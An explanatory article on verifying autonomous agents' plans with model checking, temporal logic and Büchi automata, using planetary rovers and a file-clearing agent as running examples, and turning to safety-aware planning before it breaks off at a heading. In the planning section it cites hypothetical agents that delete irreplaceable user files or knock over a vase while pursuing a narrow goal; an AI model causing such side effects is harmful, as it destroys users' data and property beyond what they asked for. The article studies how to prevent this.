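# Model Checking and Automata Theory for Verifying the Plans of Autonomous Agents

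## Agents' plans, and what it means to verify one

Model checking automatically checks whether every behaviour of a finite model satisfies a stated requirement. Computer scientists developed it in the early 1980s for concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once. Researchers in artificial intelligence later applied it to the plans of autonomous agents, such as planetary rovers and programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer. Such an agent acts without a person approving each step, so the people responsible for it want to know beforehand that its plan can never lead to certain actions, such as deleting a user's file. Much of the mathematics comes from automata theory, the study of abstract machines that move from state to state.

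### Projective and reactive plans

A plan specifies which actions an agent may take, and when. A *projective plan* is a finite course of actions that a planner works out in advance and that ends at the goal. For example, a rover's plan might be to collect a sample, drive to the lander, hand over the sample, and stop. The planner predicts what each action will do to the world and bases the rest of the plan on that prediction.

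A *reactive plan* has no last step. At each moment, the agent chooses an action based on its current state and what it observes. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011; first appeared in 2000) gives an example with three machines on another planet. A far rover collects samples, an intermediary rover carries them, and a lander receives them and transmits data to Earth. The intermediary has two states, receiving and delivering. In the delivering state, its only permitted action is to deliver. It stays in that state if the lander is transmitting, and goes back to receiving if the lander is receiving or pausing. A projective plan for the same job would list a definite number of deliveries and then stop.

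States also give an agent a simple memory, since it can respond differently to the same sensor reading depending on its state. However, Gordon concedes that researchers know far more about generating projective plans automatically, and that it is unclear how much of this knowledge applies to plans that never end.

### Transition systems, behaviours and properties

One mathematical object covers both kinds of plan. A *transition system* has a finite set of states, some of them initial, together with the allowed moves between states and labels for what is true or done in each. A simple projective plan is a chain of states with a last link, while a reactive plan contains loops. (Gordon's automata carry their actions on the arrows between states. The difference is bookkeeping, because a state can record the action that led to it.)

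Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, described the same object more simply, as a set of states, a relation between each state and its possible successors, and the initial states. Pnueli noted that this description fits engineering and even biological systems as well as ordinary programs, and gave programs for driving robots as an example. The only restriction is that change must happen in discrete steps. Pnueli also allowed infinitely many states, which the basic form of model checking does not.

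A state may have several allowed moves, either because the designer has left the agent a choice or because the next state depends on the weather or on another agent. Gordon deliberately does not model how an agent chooses among its permitted actions. Verification is no less rigorous as a result, because a requirement that holds for every permitted choice holds whichever one the agent makes.

A *behaviour* is a sequence of states that starts in an initial state and follows allowed moves. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a *property* as a set of behaviours, and a system has the property when all its behaviours belong to the set. A single behaviour outside the set, called a *counterexample*, therefore refutes the claim that the system has the property. Because each behaviour has or lacks a property by itself, "the rover reaches the lander in at least nine runs out of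 ten" is not a property in this sense.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a notation for properties of single sequences. It starts from basic statements such as p and q, each true or false in any given state, joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and adds operators for time:

- □p, "always p", holds when p is true now and in every later state.
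- ◇p, "eventually p", holds when p is true now or in some later state.
- p U q, "p until q", holds when q is true now or later and p is true in every state before that.

"Until" is enough to define the other two. ◇p is short for "true until p", and □p is short for ¬◇¬p, which means that p holds now and in every later state.

Gordon imposes two requirements on the planetary machines. The first, □¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit), is an *invariance property*, which has the general form □¬p. It means that the intermediary never delivers while the lander is transmitting. The second, □(F-deliver → ◇L-receive), is a *response property*, which has the form □(p → ◇q). It means that whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives. The intermediary's own plan does not guarantee the invariance property, because a rover in the delivering state will deliver even if the lander is transmitting.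 Whether this can happen depends on how the three plans run together, and Gordon doubts that most readers could tell from the diagrams, even though they are small. A model checker found that both requirements hold.

The order of operators matters. □◇p means that p holds infinitely often, while ◇□p means that p always holds from some point on. A rover that keeps leaving its charger and returning to it forever satisfies □◇(at charger) but not ◇□(at charger).

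All this assumes infinite behaviours, but a projective plan ends. Alpern and Schneider handle a terminating execution by repeating its final state forever. Under that convention, □p means that p holds in every state up to and including the last, and ◇p means that p holds in at least one of those states. The formulas □◇p and ◇□p become equivalent, since both mean that p holds in the final state. One can also evaluate formulas directly on the finite sequence. The results are the same for the three operators above, but can differ for "next", another LTL operator, because the last state of a finite sequence has no successor, whereas a repeated final state is followed by itself.

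Computation tree logic (CTL) is a branching logic, which means it describes the tree of possible futures from each state. Its formulas distinguish what happens along every future from what happens along at least one. In *Turing Lecture*, Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis give an example of a requirement that CTL can express and LTL cannot: from every reachable state, some path leads back to the start.

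### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties one may want to prove about a program into two types. A *safety property* is a claim that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* is a claim that something must happen. The division grew out of Robert Floyd's earlier method for single-process programs. Floyd had proved separately that a program never stops with a wrong answer and that it does stop. Both ideas needed generalising because few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop, as Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*.

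Lamport made safety rigorous in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness a year later. Their definitions turn on what a finite beginning of a behaviour can settle:

- P is a safety property if every behaviour that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can put things right.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that brings the whole into P.

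Gordon's invariance property is a safety property. If the intermediary ever delivers during a transmission, it does so for the first time at a particular step, and nothing afterwards undoes it. The response property is a liveness property. However long the lander has gone without receiving, it might still receive at the next step, so no observer watching the run could ever report a violation. Freedom from deadlock is also a safety property because the system enters a deadlock at an identifiable moment, even though a deadlock means that nothing further happens.

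Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. "p until q" combines a safety part (p does not fail before q arrives) with a liveness part (q does arrive). Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S contain every behaviour whose finite beginnings all have a continuation in P. S is the smallest safety property that includes P. Let L contain the behaviours in P together with all those outside S. A behaviour in both S and L must be in P, so the intersection is exactly P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If a beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

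The same paper also shows that, as long as there are at least two states, every property is the intersection of two *liveness* properties. The first theorem is therefore useful because of the particular way it splits P, with S containing everything in P that a finite observation could refute and L containing the rest. The two parts also need different proofs. A safety proof shows that each step preserves some condition, while a liveness proof shows that some quantity keeps decreasing and cannot decrease forever.

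Invariance properties are the simplest safety properties because you can tell whether a state is bad by examining that state alone. Other safety properties depend on history, such as "the lander never transmits before it has calibrated its antenna". In a 1977 paper, Lamport asserted that extra variables can turn any safety property into an invariance property. Here, one variable recording whether calibration has taken place is enough. The requirement becomes "the lander never transmits while the variable is false", and the task reduces to checking whether the system can reach a state that violates it.

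The everyday meaning of "safe" differs from the technical one. Most people would call a rescue robot unsafe if it never set out towards an injured person, but the requirement it breaks, that every call for help eventually brings a response, is a liveness property. Adding a time limit, such as "within ten steps", makes it a safety property, because a violation is then clear at the eleventh step. Conversely, "the lander never pauses twice in a row" is a safety property even though no harm is at stake. The logic also does not specify which outcomes are harmful. Under Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm. Gordon finds this law too general to implement. Someone has to translate it into specific requirements, such as "Never delete a user's file", and a checker will test only those.

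### Verification, testing and proof by hand

Verifying a plan means establishing that all its behaviours have the property in question, whereas testing checks only some of them. Lamport objected to relying on tests because concurrent processes can interleave their steps in too many ways to test exhaustively, and the errors that remain tend to be subtle and to cause occasional, mysterious failures. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 different orders. Three such processes can interleave in more than five trillion, so even a million tests would cover only a tiny fraction of them.

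In the 1970s the alternative was a proof by hand. In Lamport's first example, a producer puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, and a consumer takes them out. The claim is that the number of messages in the buffer always stays between 0 and b. The proof attaches an assertion to each point in each process and shows that every step leads from a true assertion to a true one. Because the processes run concurrently, it must also show that no step of one process falsifies an assertion attached to the other. One proof covers every buffer size, whereas a model checker working on a finite model would have to check each size separately.

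The drawback is that the prover has to find the right assertions. A condition can hold throughout every execution and still be impossible to prove this way, because the proof has to show that each step preserves the condition from any state that satisfies it, including states the program never reaches. The prover must then find a stronger condition that each step does preserve. Emerson and colleagues report that such proofs worked for small programs, though a short program might need a long proof, and that the manual method did not scale to large ones. A failed attempt was also hard to interpret, because the program might be wrong or the prover might have overlooked a valid proof.

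Model checking searches through a system's states instead of searching for a proof. This is feasible because a system can have far fewer states than behaviours. If a state records only each process's position in its program, the three ten-step processes with their five trillion interleavings have only 1,331 joint states (11 positions for each process, so 11³). The user doesn't have to invent assertions, and when the property fails, most model checkers return a counterexample that shows how it fails. However, the model must be finite and small enough to search.

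### The early history

These ideas came from separate fields. In 1962 the logician J. Richard Büchi published a theory of finite automata that read infinite sequences (now called Büchi automata), which he developed for a problem about the logic of arithmetic. In 1977 Pnueli proposed temporal logic for reasoning about programs, especially operating systems and other software that does not normally halt. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced model checking in 1981, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis introduced it independently in 1982 (dates from Clarke and Lerda, *Model Checking*). Emerson remembers the early reaction as mostly confusion and disinterest; logicians of the time asked whether a formula could be true in some structure, and few saw why anyone would test it against one given structure. Vardi and Wolper (1986), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program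 Verification*, then connected Büchi's automata to Pnueli's logic by converting an LTL formula into an automaton, so that a program and its specification could both be treated as automata. Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, calls this path from the logic of arithmetic to working verification tools unlikely.

### Checking afterwards or building in

Researchers differ on whether it is better to build safety into the search for a plan or to check it on the finished plan. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked how to stop artificial agents from causing harm while obeying orders. As Gordon describes their method, the planner adds an action to a projective plan only if the action's effects do not violate a prohibition. Gordon took up the same challenge for reactive plans, but checks the plan after it is built. A designer or a learning algorithm first produces a complete automaton,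 then a model checker tests it against the requirements and tests it again when learning changes the plan. Other researchers hold that searching for a plan and checking one are fundamentally the same search.

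## The case for checking a plan as an automaton

People who prefer to check a finished plan treat both the plan and the requirement as sets of behaviours. Automata theorists call the set that a plan S allows its *language*, L(S), and write L(P) for the set that a requirement P permits. The plan is safe if L(S) ⊆ L(P), meaning that the requirement permits every behaviour the plan allows.

Both sets are usually infinite, so they can't be compared member by member. But a finite automaton can describe each set, and a computer can compare the two automata. The computer scientist Orna Kupferman describes the approach as reducing a question about a system and its specification to the question of whether one automaton's language contains another's. The same program can therefore check any plan against any requirement, provided that someone can write both as finite automata.

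The running example here is a small agent that clears old files from a disk. In its Scan state it looks for old files, in Backup it copies them, in Delete it tries to remove them, and in Report it writes to a log. It starts in Scan and follows these moves forever:

- Scan → Backup, or Scan → Delete
- Backup → Delete
- Delete → Delete (a retry), or Delete → Report
- Report → Scan

The owner of the disk requires that the agent delete nothing before its first backup and that every deletion eventually lead to a report.

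### Büchi automata

An ordinary finite automaton changes state as it reads each symbol of a finite word, and accepts the word if it finishes in an accepting state. A plan that never finishes has no final state to check, so a *Büchi automaton* accepts an infinite sequence if some run on that sequence visits an accepting state infinitely often. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, suggests picturing a green light that is on whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. A run on an infinite sequence is accepting if the light is on infinitely often.

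Formally, a Büchi automaton has an alphabet Σ, a finite set Q of states, a set Q₀ of initial states, a set F of accepting states, and a relation δ that specifies which states may follow a given state on a given symbol. A run on the sequence a₀a₁a₂… is a sequence of states q₀q₁q₂… in which q₀ belongs to Q₀ and δ allows the move from qᵢ to qᵢ₊₁ on aᵢ, for every i. The run is accepting if at least one member of F occurs in it infinitely often. In general, a symbol lists the basic statements that are true at one moment, but for the file-clearing agent, the name of its current state is enough.

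Turning a plan into a Büchi automaton takes almost no work. Every state of the plan is accepting, so the automaton accepts every run and its language is exactly the plan's set of behaviours.

An automaton is *nondeterministic* if it sometimes has more than one possible next state for the same symbol. It accepts a sequence if at least one possible run is accepting. Every nondeterministic automaton on finite words has a deterministic equivalent, but on infinite sequences nondeterministic automata can accept some languages that deterministic ones cannot. Vardi's example is the set of sequences of 0s and 1s that contain only finitely many 0s. A nondeterministic automaton can accept this set with two states. It stays in the first while reading any symbols, and at some point moves to the second, which is accepting and can read only 1s.

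No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts this set. If one did, it would reach an accepting state after reading enough 1s, because the sequence 111… belongs to the set. After a 0 and enough further 1s, it would reach an accepting state again, and this could be repeated indefinitely. Because the automaton has finitely many states, it would be in the same state at two of these moments. Repeating the input between them forever would produce a sequence that the automaton accepts but that has infinitely many 0s and so isn't in the set.

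### Negating the requirement and translating it

To test whether L(S) is contained in L(P), one can look for a sequence in L(S) that is not in L(P). This requires an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences that violate P. The obvious way to get one is to build an automaton for P and then complement it, which produces an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences the original rejects.

Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states of a deterministic automaton on finite words gives its complement. This fails for Büchi automata. Vardi gives the example of an automaton that only alternates between two states, one of them accepting. It accepts its only possible input both before and after the swap, because it visits both states infinitely often. Correct methods exist, but the complement of an automaton with n states can have up to 2^O(n log n) states, according to Vojnar's 2024/25 lecture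 *Automata-based LTL Model Checking*. Since n may already be exponential in the length of the formula, the size of the complement can be doubly exponential in that length.

The solution is to negate the formula instead, which adds a single symbol, and translate ¬P directly. For example, the negation of □¬p is ◇p, and the negation of the response property □(p → ◇q) is ◇(p ∧ □¬q), which means that p occurs at some point and q never occurs from then on.

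Vardi and Wolper showed that every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying it. Wolper, in *Constructing Automata from Temporal Logic Formulas*, explains the construction through a thought experiment. Imagine labelling every position of an infinite sequence with those parts of the formula that hold from that position onwards. The labels have to obey four rules:

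1. Each label is consistent. It never contains both p and ¬p, a label with "a ∧ b" also contains a and b, and a label with "a ∨ b" contains at least one of them.
2. The basic statements in a label agree with the symbol at that position.
3. Neighbouring labels fit together. If a label contains "next a", the following label contains a. If a label contains "a U b", then either it also contains b, or it contains a and the following label contains "a U b" again.
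4. Whenever a label contains "a U b", b does arrive at that position or later.

The "until" part of the third rule comes from the equivalence a U b ≡ b ∨ (a ∧ next(a U b)). This equivalence splits a claim about the whole future into a claim about the current position and a claim to check at the next position.

An automaton can enforce the first three rules through its states and moves alone, because each rule involves at most two neighbouring positions. Its states are the possible labels, its moves are the pairs of labels that fit together, and its initial states are the labels that contain the whole formula. The fourth rule can span any distance. Without it, the labels could carry "a U b" forward forever while b never held. The Büchi condition enforces this rule by requiring that, for each "until" in the formula, the run is infinitely often in a state whose label either contains b or does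 not contain "a U b". For a formula with k of these conditions, the construction uses k copies of the automaton, and a run moves from each copy to the next when it meets that copy's condition. A run that cycles through all the copies infinitely often therefore meets every condition infinitely often.

The exponential worst case comes from using sets of subformulas as states. A formula with n subformulas can produce up to 2ⁿ states, which is more than a million for n = 20. Vojnar's example, p U q, has three subformulas (p, q and the whole formula), so there are eight ways to mark them true or false, five of which are consistent. But *Algorithms for Model Checking*, a set of course notes from the University of Porto, shows that two states are enough for this formula. The automaton stays in its first state while p holds, moves to an accepting state when q holds, and remains there whatever comes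 next.

The original construction was exponential in every case. Wolper reports that later versions build only the states they need, and that in experiments the formulas people use most often in verification yield quite small automata. The Porto notes give automata with one state for □p and two each for ◇p and □(p → ◇q). The exponential worst case remains, but it rarely matters in this part of the method because requirements tend to be short.

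One can also skip the formula and draw the automaton of violations by hand, which is useful because Büchi automata can express requirements that LTL cannot. Vojnar's example is a requirement that q may occur only together with every second p. For the file-clearing agent, that could mean that an alert may occur only with an even-numbered deletion.

### The product and the search for a cycle

The next step is to run the plan and the automaton for ¬P side by side. A state of their *product* is a pair, with one state from each, and the product can move only when both can move on the same symbol. Because every state of the plan is accepting, a pair is accepting whenever its state from the ¬P automaton is. Combining two arbitrary Büchi automata is more complicated because they may reach their accepting states at different times. The product accepts exactly the behaviours that the plan allows and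 the requirement forbids, so the plan is safe if and only if the product accepts nothing.

Gordon uses the same operation to combine several agents into one joint plan, and treats the automaton for ¬P as one more agent. Each additional agent multiplies the number of joint states, which is the method's main practical drawback.

We can determine whether the product accepts any sequence by examining paths in a finite graph. If it accepts a sequence, the accepting run visits accepting states infinitely often. There are only finitely many such states, so the run must visit at least one of them, say t, infinitely often. So there is a path from an initial state to t, and a path from t back to itself. Conversely, given two such paths, following the first once and then repeating the second forever produces an accepting run. The plan therefore violates the requirement exactly when the product contains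 a reachable cycle through an accepting state.

A naive program would list the reachable accepting states and start a new search from each one to check whether any path leads back to it. In the worst case, it searches the whole graph once for every accepting state. *Memory Efficient Algorithms for the Verification of Temporal Properties* (Courcoubetis, Vardi and colleagues, 1990) showed how to do the same check in about the time of two searches, using a method now known as *nested depth-first search*.

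A depth-first search follows one path as far as it can, then backs up to the last state with an unexplored move. The outer search explores the product this way from the initial states. Whenever it is about to back out of an accepting state, an inner search starts there and looks for a path back to that state. The inner searches share one set of marks, so none enters a state that an earlier one visited.

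Courcoubetis and colleagues prove that sharing the marks can't cause a missed violation. The concern is that an earlier inner search might have marked a state on a cycle that a later one has to find. Suppose that an inner search from f marked a state on a cycle through g, and that the outer search backs out of g later than f. Then f can reach g, and since the outer search still backed out of f first, f must itself lie on a cycle. The algorithm would therefore have found a violation before it came to g. This argument depends on starting the inner searches as the outer search backs out. Gordon's version instead starts an inner search as soon as it meets an accepting state, and wipes the marks each time. That is also correct, and convenient for stopping at the first error, but in the worst case it repeats work as the naive program does.

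When the inner search succeeds, the two search paths contain the counterexample. The outer path leads from an initial state to the accepting state, and the inner path leads around the cycle and back to it. Any plan that violates an LTL requirement therefore has a violation that consists of a finite stem followed by a finite loop, so a person can write it down and trace it through the plan even though the behaviour itself is infinite.

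In practice the program builds the product during the search, generating each pair only when the search reaches it. Vojnar explains that this saves work in two ways. The program can stop at the first violating cycle, which helps because faulty systems often have many strange extra states. It can also ignore any move of the plan that the automaton for ¬P cannot match, since following that move cannot lead to a violation. The model checker Spin uses nested depth-first search. It writes the negated formula as a small program called a "never claim" and runs it in step with the model.

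### When a reachability search is enough

Checking an invariance property □¬p doesn't require a search for cycles. The automaton for its negation, ◇p, moves to an accepting state when p occurs and stays there. Because the plan can always make another move, a run of the product that reaches an accepting state will keep visiting accepting states forever. The check therefore only has to determine whether the product can reach one. Gordon's checker for invariance properties doesn't build a property automaton. It makes one pass over everything the plan can reach and compares each action with a list of forbidden ones.

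Courcoubetis and colleagues note that the same shortcut works for safety properties that depend on history. The property automaton tracks the relevant history, as Lamport's extra variables do. A violation again means reaching a bad state, so only liveness properties need the search for cycles.

Engineers used reachability searches on communication protocols before model checking existed. According to Courcoubetis and colleagues, automated searches found errors in published standards, including X.21. These searches could detect general faults such as deadlocks. But to check whether a protocol met its specification, someone first had to translate the specification by hand into a statement about the graph of states, a step that the automaton for ¬P makes automatic.

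### Checking for deletions before the first backup

The first requirement on the file-clearing agent is a safety property. A behaviour violates it if a Delete occurs before any Backup, which in LTL is (¬Backup) U Delete. An automaton with three states can recognise this. It starts in "waiting", and this table gives its next state for each symbol:

| Current state | Reads Scan or Report | Reads Backup | Reads Delete |
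|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | waiting | backed up | bad |
| backed up | backed up | backed up | backed up |
| bad | bad | bad | bad |

Only "bad" is accepting. The plan has four states and the automaton three, so the product has 12.

The agent begins in Scan, which leaves the automaton in "waiting", so the search starts at (Scan, waiting). From there the agent can move to Backup or Delete. Moving to Backup leads to (Backup, backed up), from which no bad state can be reached. Moving to Delete leads to (Delete, bad), and the check fails. The counterexample, Scan followed by Delete, is the shortest possible. If the search continued past this error, it would reach nine of the 12 product states, four of which are bad.

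The counterexample also suggests the repair, which is to remove the move from Scan to Delete. The search then goes through (Scan, waiting), (Backup, backed up), (Delete, backed up), (Report, backed up) and (Scan, backed up), and from there back to (Backup, backed up). That makes five reachable states out of 12. None of them is bad, so the repaired plan satisfies the requirement in every behaviour, including the infinitely many that differ only in how often the agent retries a deletion. (A planner given the same graph would look for a single path that reaches a goal, whereas the checker looks for a single path that breaks the rule.)

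The search can be even shorter. The "backed up" state is there only to give the automaton a next state for every symbol. Without it, the automaton has no move when it reads Backup in the "waiting" state. The product then has no move out of (Scan, waiting), so the program finishes after checking one state.

The check verifies only the requirement as written. For example, the original plan allows the behaviour Scan, Backup, Delete, Report, Scan, Delete, which satisfies the requirement even though the agent makes no new backup before the second deletion. An owner who wants a fresh backup in every round needs a different automaton, one that goes from "backed up" to "waiting" whenever it reads Scan. The repaired plan also passes that check, because its only way into Delete from another state is through Backup.

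### Checking that every deletion leads to a report

The second requirement, □(Delete → ◇Report), is a liveness property. Its negation, ◇(Delete ∧ □¬Report), describes a behaviour in which some deletion is never followed by a report. The automaton for the negation has two states. In "watching", it can read anything and stay there. When it reads Delete, it can also move to "unanswered", which is accepting. In "unanswered", it stays there on any input except Report, for which it has no move.

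The automaton needs a choice when it reads Delete, with one run for each possibility, because the sequence up to that point doesn't determine whether a report will follow. Gordon notes that no finite deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise the violations of a response property. Gordon's program needs deterministic automata, so it checks a weaker requirement, that a response follows the *first* trigger. Checking either requirement gave the same result on every plan in Gordon's experiments.

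The repaired plan and this automaton have eight joint states, and five are reachable. One of these, (Delete, unanswered), is accepting. The agent can retry a deletion, so this state has a move to itself. The check fails because that move is a reachable cycle through an accepting state. The stem of the counterexample is Scan, Backup, and the loop is Delete, repeated forever. In this run, the agent keeps trying to remove a file it can't remove and never reports anything.

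This fault occurs only if the deletion never succeeds. We can rule that out with a *fairness assumption*, here □◇¬Delete, which means that the agent never stays in Delete forever. The program then checks the weaker statement □◇¬Delete → □(Delete → ◇Report), so a counterexample must satisfy the assumption and violate the requirement. A violating cycle in the product must now include both an "unanswered" state and a state where the agent is not in Delete. The only cycle through "unanswered" is the endless retry, which never leaves Delete, so the check succeeds.

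Courcoubetis and colleagues describe how to search for cycles that must include a state from each of several sets. With k sets, the search runs on k copies of the product, much as in the translation of formulas. With two sets, the file-clearing agent would need 16 states instead of eight.

The result now depends on the assumption, which the checker does not test. If another program has locked the file permanently, or the agent lacks permission to delete it, the assumption is false and the agent may well retry forever.

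The alternative is to change the plan to limit retries. For a limit of three attempts, the owner replaces Delete with three states, Delete 1, Delete 2 and Delete 3. Each of the first two can lead to the next attempt or to Report, and Delete 3 can lead only to Report. Every cycle in the plan now passes through Report, so the requirement holds without any assumption about the disk. The plan also satisfies a stronger requirement, that a report follows within three steps of any attempt. However, the plan is larger, and Report has a weaker meaning because it has to cover failed deletions as well as successful ones. Since the plan has changed, the owner should also repeat the check for early deletions. The new plan passes, with seven of 18 product states reachable.

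The limit is the better repair for an agent that will run unattended, because it removes the bad behaviour, whereas the fairness assumption only excludes it from the check. Fairness assumptions are more useful for things the designer cannot control, such as whether a network will ever deliver a message.

### What makes the verdict rigorous

If the search finds no reachable accepting cycle in the product, then no behaviour of the plan violates the requirement P. This follows from the theorems above. The automaton for ¬P accepts exactly the behaviours that violate P, so the product accepts exactly those violations that the plan allows. If there were any, the product would have a reachable accepting cycle.

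Gordon gives the example of a control system meant to make buildings more resistant to earthquakes. A model checker found an error that would have made the system apply force in a way that worsened the vibrations.

The procedure also always ends with a yes or a no. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules this out for programs in general. No algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A program with unlimited memory may never return to an earlier configuration, so running it longer can always produce something new. The file-clearing agent and the three-state automaton, however, have only 12 joint states. Any run through 13 states must therefore repeat one, and the search can stop once it has checked every state it can reach.

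Vardi gives the running time as proportional to |S| · 2^O(|P|), where |S| is the size of the plan and |P| is the length of the requirement. The time grows linearly with the plan and exponentially with the requirement, which Vardi considers reasonable because requirements are usually short. The exponential growth is probably unavoidable, because the problem is PSPACE-complete in the length of the requirement. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers believe some of those problems take more than polynomial time.

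A failed check is as informative as a successful one because the user can verify the failure independently. Anyone can trace the counterexample through the plan and see whether the plan allows each step and whether the result breaks the requirement. A successful check comes with no similar evidence, so the user has to rely on the program that ran it.

The search for accepting cycles can also expose some mistakes in the requirement itself, before it is combined with a plan. If the automaton for ¬P accepts nothing, P forbids nothing and every plan will pass. If the automaton for P accepts nothing, no plan can pass. Vardi remarks that a specification no behaviour can satisfy is most likely an error. Neither test will catch a requirement that forbids the wrong things.

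All of this depends on an exhaustive search, which one memory-saving technique gives up. Courcoubetis and colleagues consider storing a single bit for each visited state, at an address computed from the state's name. Two states may share an address, and the program then mistakes the second for one it has already visited and skips it. It can therefore miss a violation, though it never reports one that isn't there. They say the algorithm in this form should be viewed more as a systematic debugging tool than as a verification tool. We can claim to have covered every behaviour only if the program can tell all the states apart.

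### Gordon's reasons for writing plans as automata

The method requires plans to be written as automata, so the case for it depends partly on whether automata are a good way to write plans. Gordon gives four reasons for preferring automata to classical plans, which are projective.

The most basic reason to check a plan as an automaton is that an automaton can run forever, which suits an agent that has work to do for as long as the disk is in use. Such an agent can also learn by changing its plan between actions.

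Gordon gives three other reasons for using automata. First, a designer can use states to represent subtasks, which breaks the plan into smaller units and may make it easier to understand. Second, several designers can each write a plan for one agent, then combine the plans automatically and check requirements that concern all the agents together. Third, existing model checkers take automata as input, so a designer who uses them can draw on decades of theory and software. This last reason matters most for someone who wants guarantees. The ability to run forever matters less, since a classical plan can become an automaton simply by repeating its last state.

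Gordon also considers the easier option of blocking a forbidden action while the agent is running. This would stop the action but wouldn't show whether the plan still works without it. In the original file-clearing plan, an agent that chooses to go from Scan to Delete and is blocked has no instructions for what to do next. Gordon thinks removing the action from the agent's repertoire altogether would be too rigid, because the situation or the requirements may change.

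Gordon acknowledges that rules such as "if the disk is nearly full, delete the oldest file" can express a plan more briefly than an automaton, but still prefers automata for plans that need verification, because rules can interact in complex ways that make them very hard to verify. The brevity is also partly misleading, because rules that refer to n yes-or-no conditions can represent an automaton with as many as 2ⁿ states, and anyone who checks the rules exhaustively has to deal with those states in some form.

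The more serious drawback is the shortage of methods for generating such plans automatically. Gordon partly addresses this by evolving them. A program starts with a population of random automata, makes small random changes, and keeps the ones that do best in a simulated environment. Fogel had earlier used a procedure of this kind successfully on several problems, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate. But evolution selects plans for how well they perform, and a plan can perform well while allowing something terrible that never happened in the simulation. Gordon therefore has the agents' plans checked before they are used, and repaired if they fail.

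## The case for building safety into the planner

When a model checker finds a fault, someone still has to repair the plan, as the owner of the file-clearing agent did. The alternative is to give the prohibition to the *planner*, the program that searches for a plan. The planner can then reject a harmful action before adding steps that depend on it, or add another action that makes it harmless.

### Classical planning

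Most of this work uses classical planning, which produces projective plans. In its simplest form, known as STRIPS, a state is a set of facts. The facts in the set are true and all others are false. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, describe an action by three lists: its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. If a state s contains all the preconditions of an action a, then a leads to the state

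(s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a),

which is s without the deleted facts and with the added ones. Every fact that appears in neither list stays as it was. The goal is also a set of facts, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state containing the whole goal.

Suppose a full disk holds a single file, a paper. The actions *delete* and *archive* both require the paper to be on the disk. *Delete* removes that fact and adds the fact that there is free space. *Archive* adds the fact that the paper is on tape. If the goal is free space, *delete* alone is a plan.

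Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. One file describes the actions, and another gives the initial state and the goal. PDDL also allows conditional effects, which occur only if some condition holds when the agent acts.

Planning is hard because n facts allow 2ⁿ states. Some planners search forwards from the initial state. Others start from the goal, choose an action that achieves it, and treat that action's unmet preconditions as subgoals. *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning* (Bacchus and Kabanza, 2000) notes that even restricted versions of planning are PSPACE-complete, as LTL model checking is.

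### Why a goal leaves side effects open

A goal restricts only the facts it mentions, and only in the final state. If a state has 30 true-or-false facts and the goal mentions one, more than 500 million final states satisfy it. Nothing in the goal requires the planner to archive the paper before deleting it, and the plan that skips archiving is shorter.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box, and so will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer wanted the robot to move the box subject to common-sense constraints, but left those constraints out of the reward. Klassen and colleagues define a side effect as any change that a plan causes and the goal did not explicitly prescribe. That definition includes harmless changes, so someone still has to specify which changes are harmful.

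### Weld and Etzioni's two constraints

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, start from two failures of this kind. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent, told to bring disk use below 90%, deletes irreplaceable LaTeX documents without backing them up. The paper asks four questions:

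- How should one formalise harm?
- How can an agent avoid harmful actions at an affordable computational cost?
- What should it do when its goals conflict with avoiding harm?
- When should it prevent people from harming themselves?

Weld and Etzioni considered several existing approaches. A utility function, which ranks states of the world, could represent harm, but the planner would have to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and might have to examine every plan to do so. A general temporal logic could express the prohibitions, but using it to prove that each action is harmless was intractable. A designer could engineer a reactive agent to be safe, but would have to repeat the work for every goal and every user with a different notion of harm. They therefore chose a restricted language with two kinds of constraint, *dont-disturb* and *restore*.

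Dont-disturb(C) forbids the agent to make C false. To protect files that have no backup, C is "f is on tape or f is a file on the disk", where f can be any file. Let W₀ be the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the jth action. A sequence of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every substitution θ of particular objects for the variables in C:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

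Here W ⊨ Cθ means that Cθ holds in state W. In LTL, the constraint amounts to □Cθ for each instance of C that is true at the start, so it is a set of invariance properties. If the planner leaves the order of some actions open, every possible order must satisfy the constraint.

Dont-disturb constraints take the initial state as their baseline. If one protects the privacy of a user's files and a file is already public, the agent doesn't have to make it private. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so these constraints can never contradict one another. Constraints that simply require a condition C to be true can conflict, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a given set of them does.

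### Detecting and removing a threat

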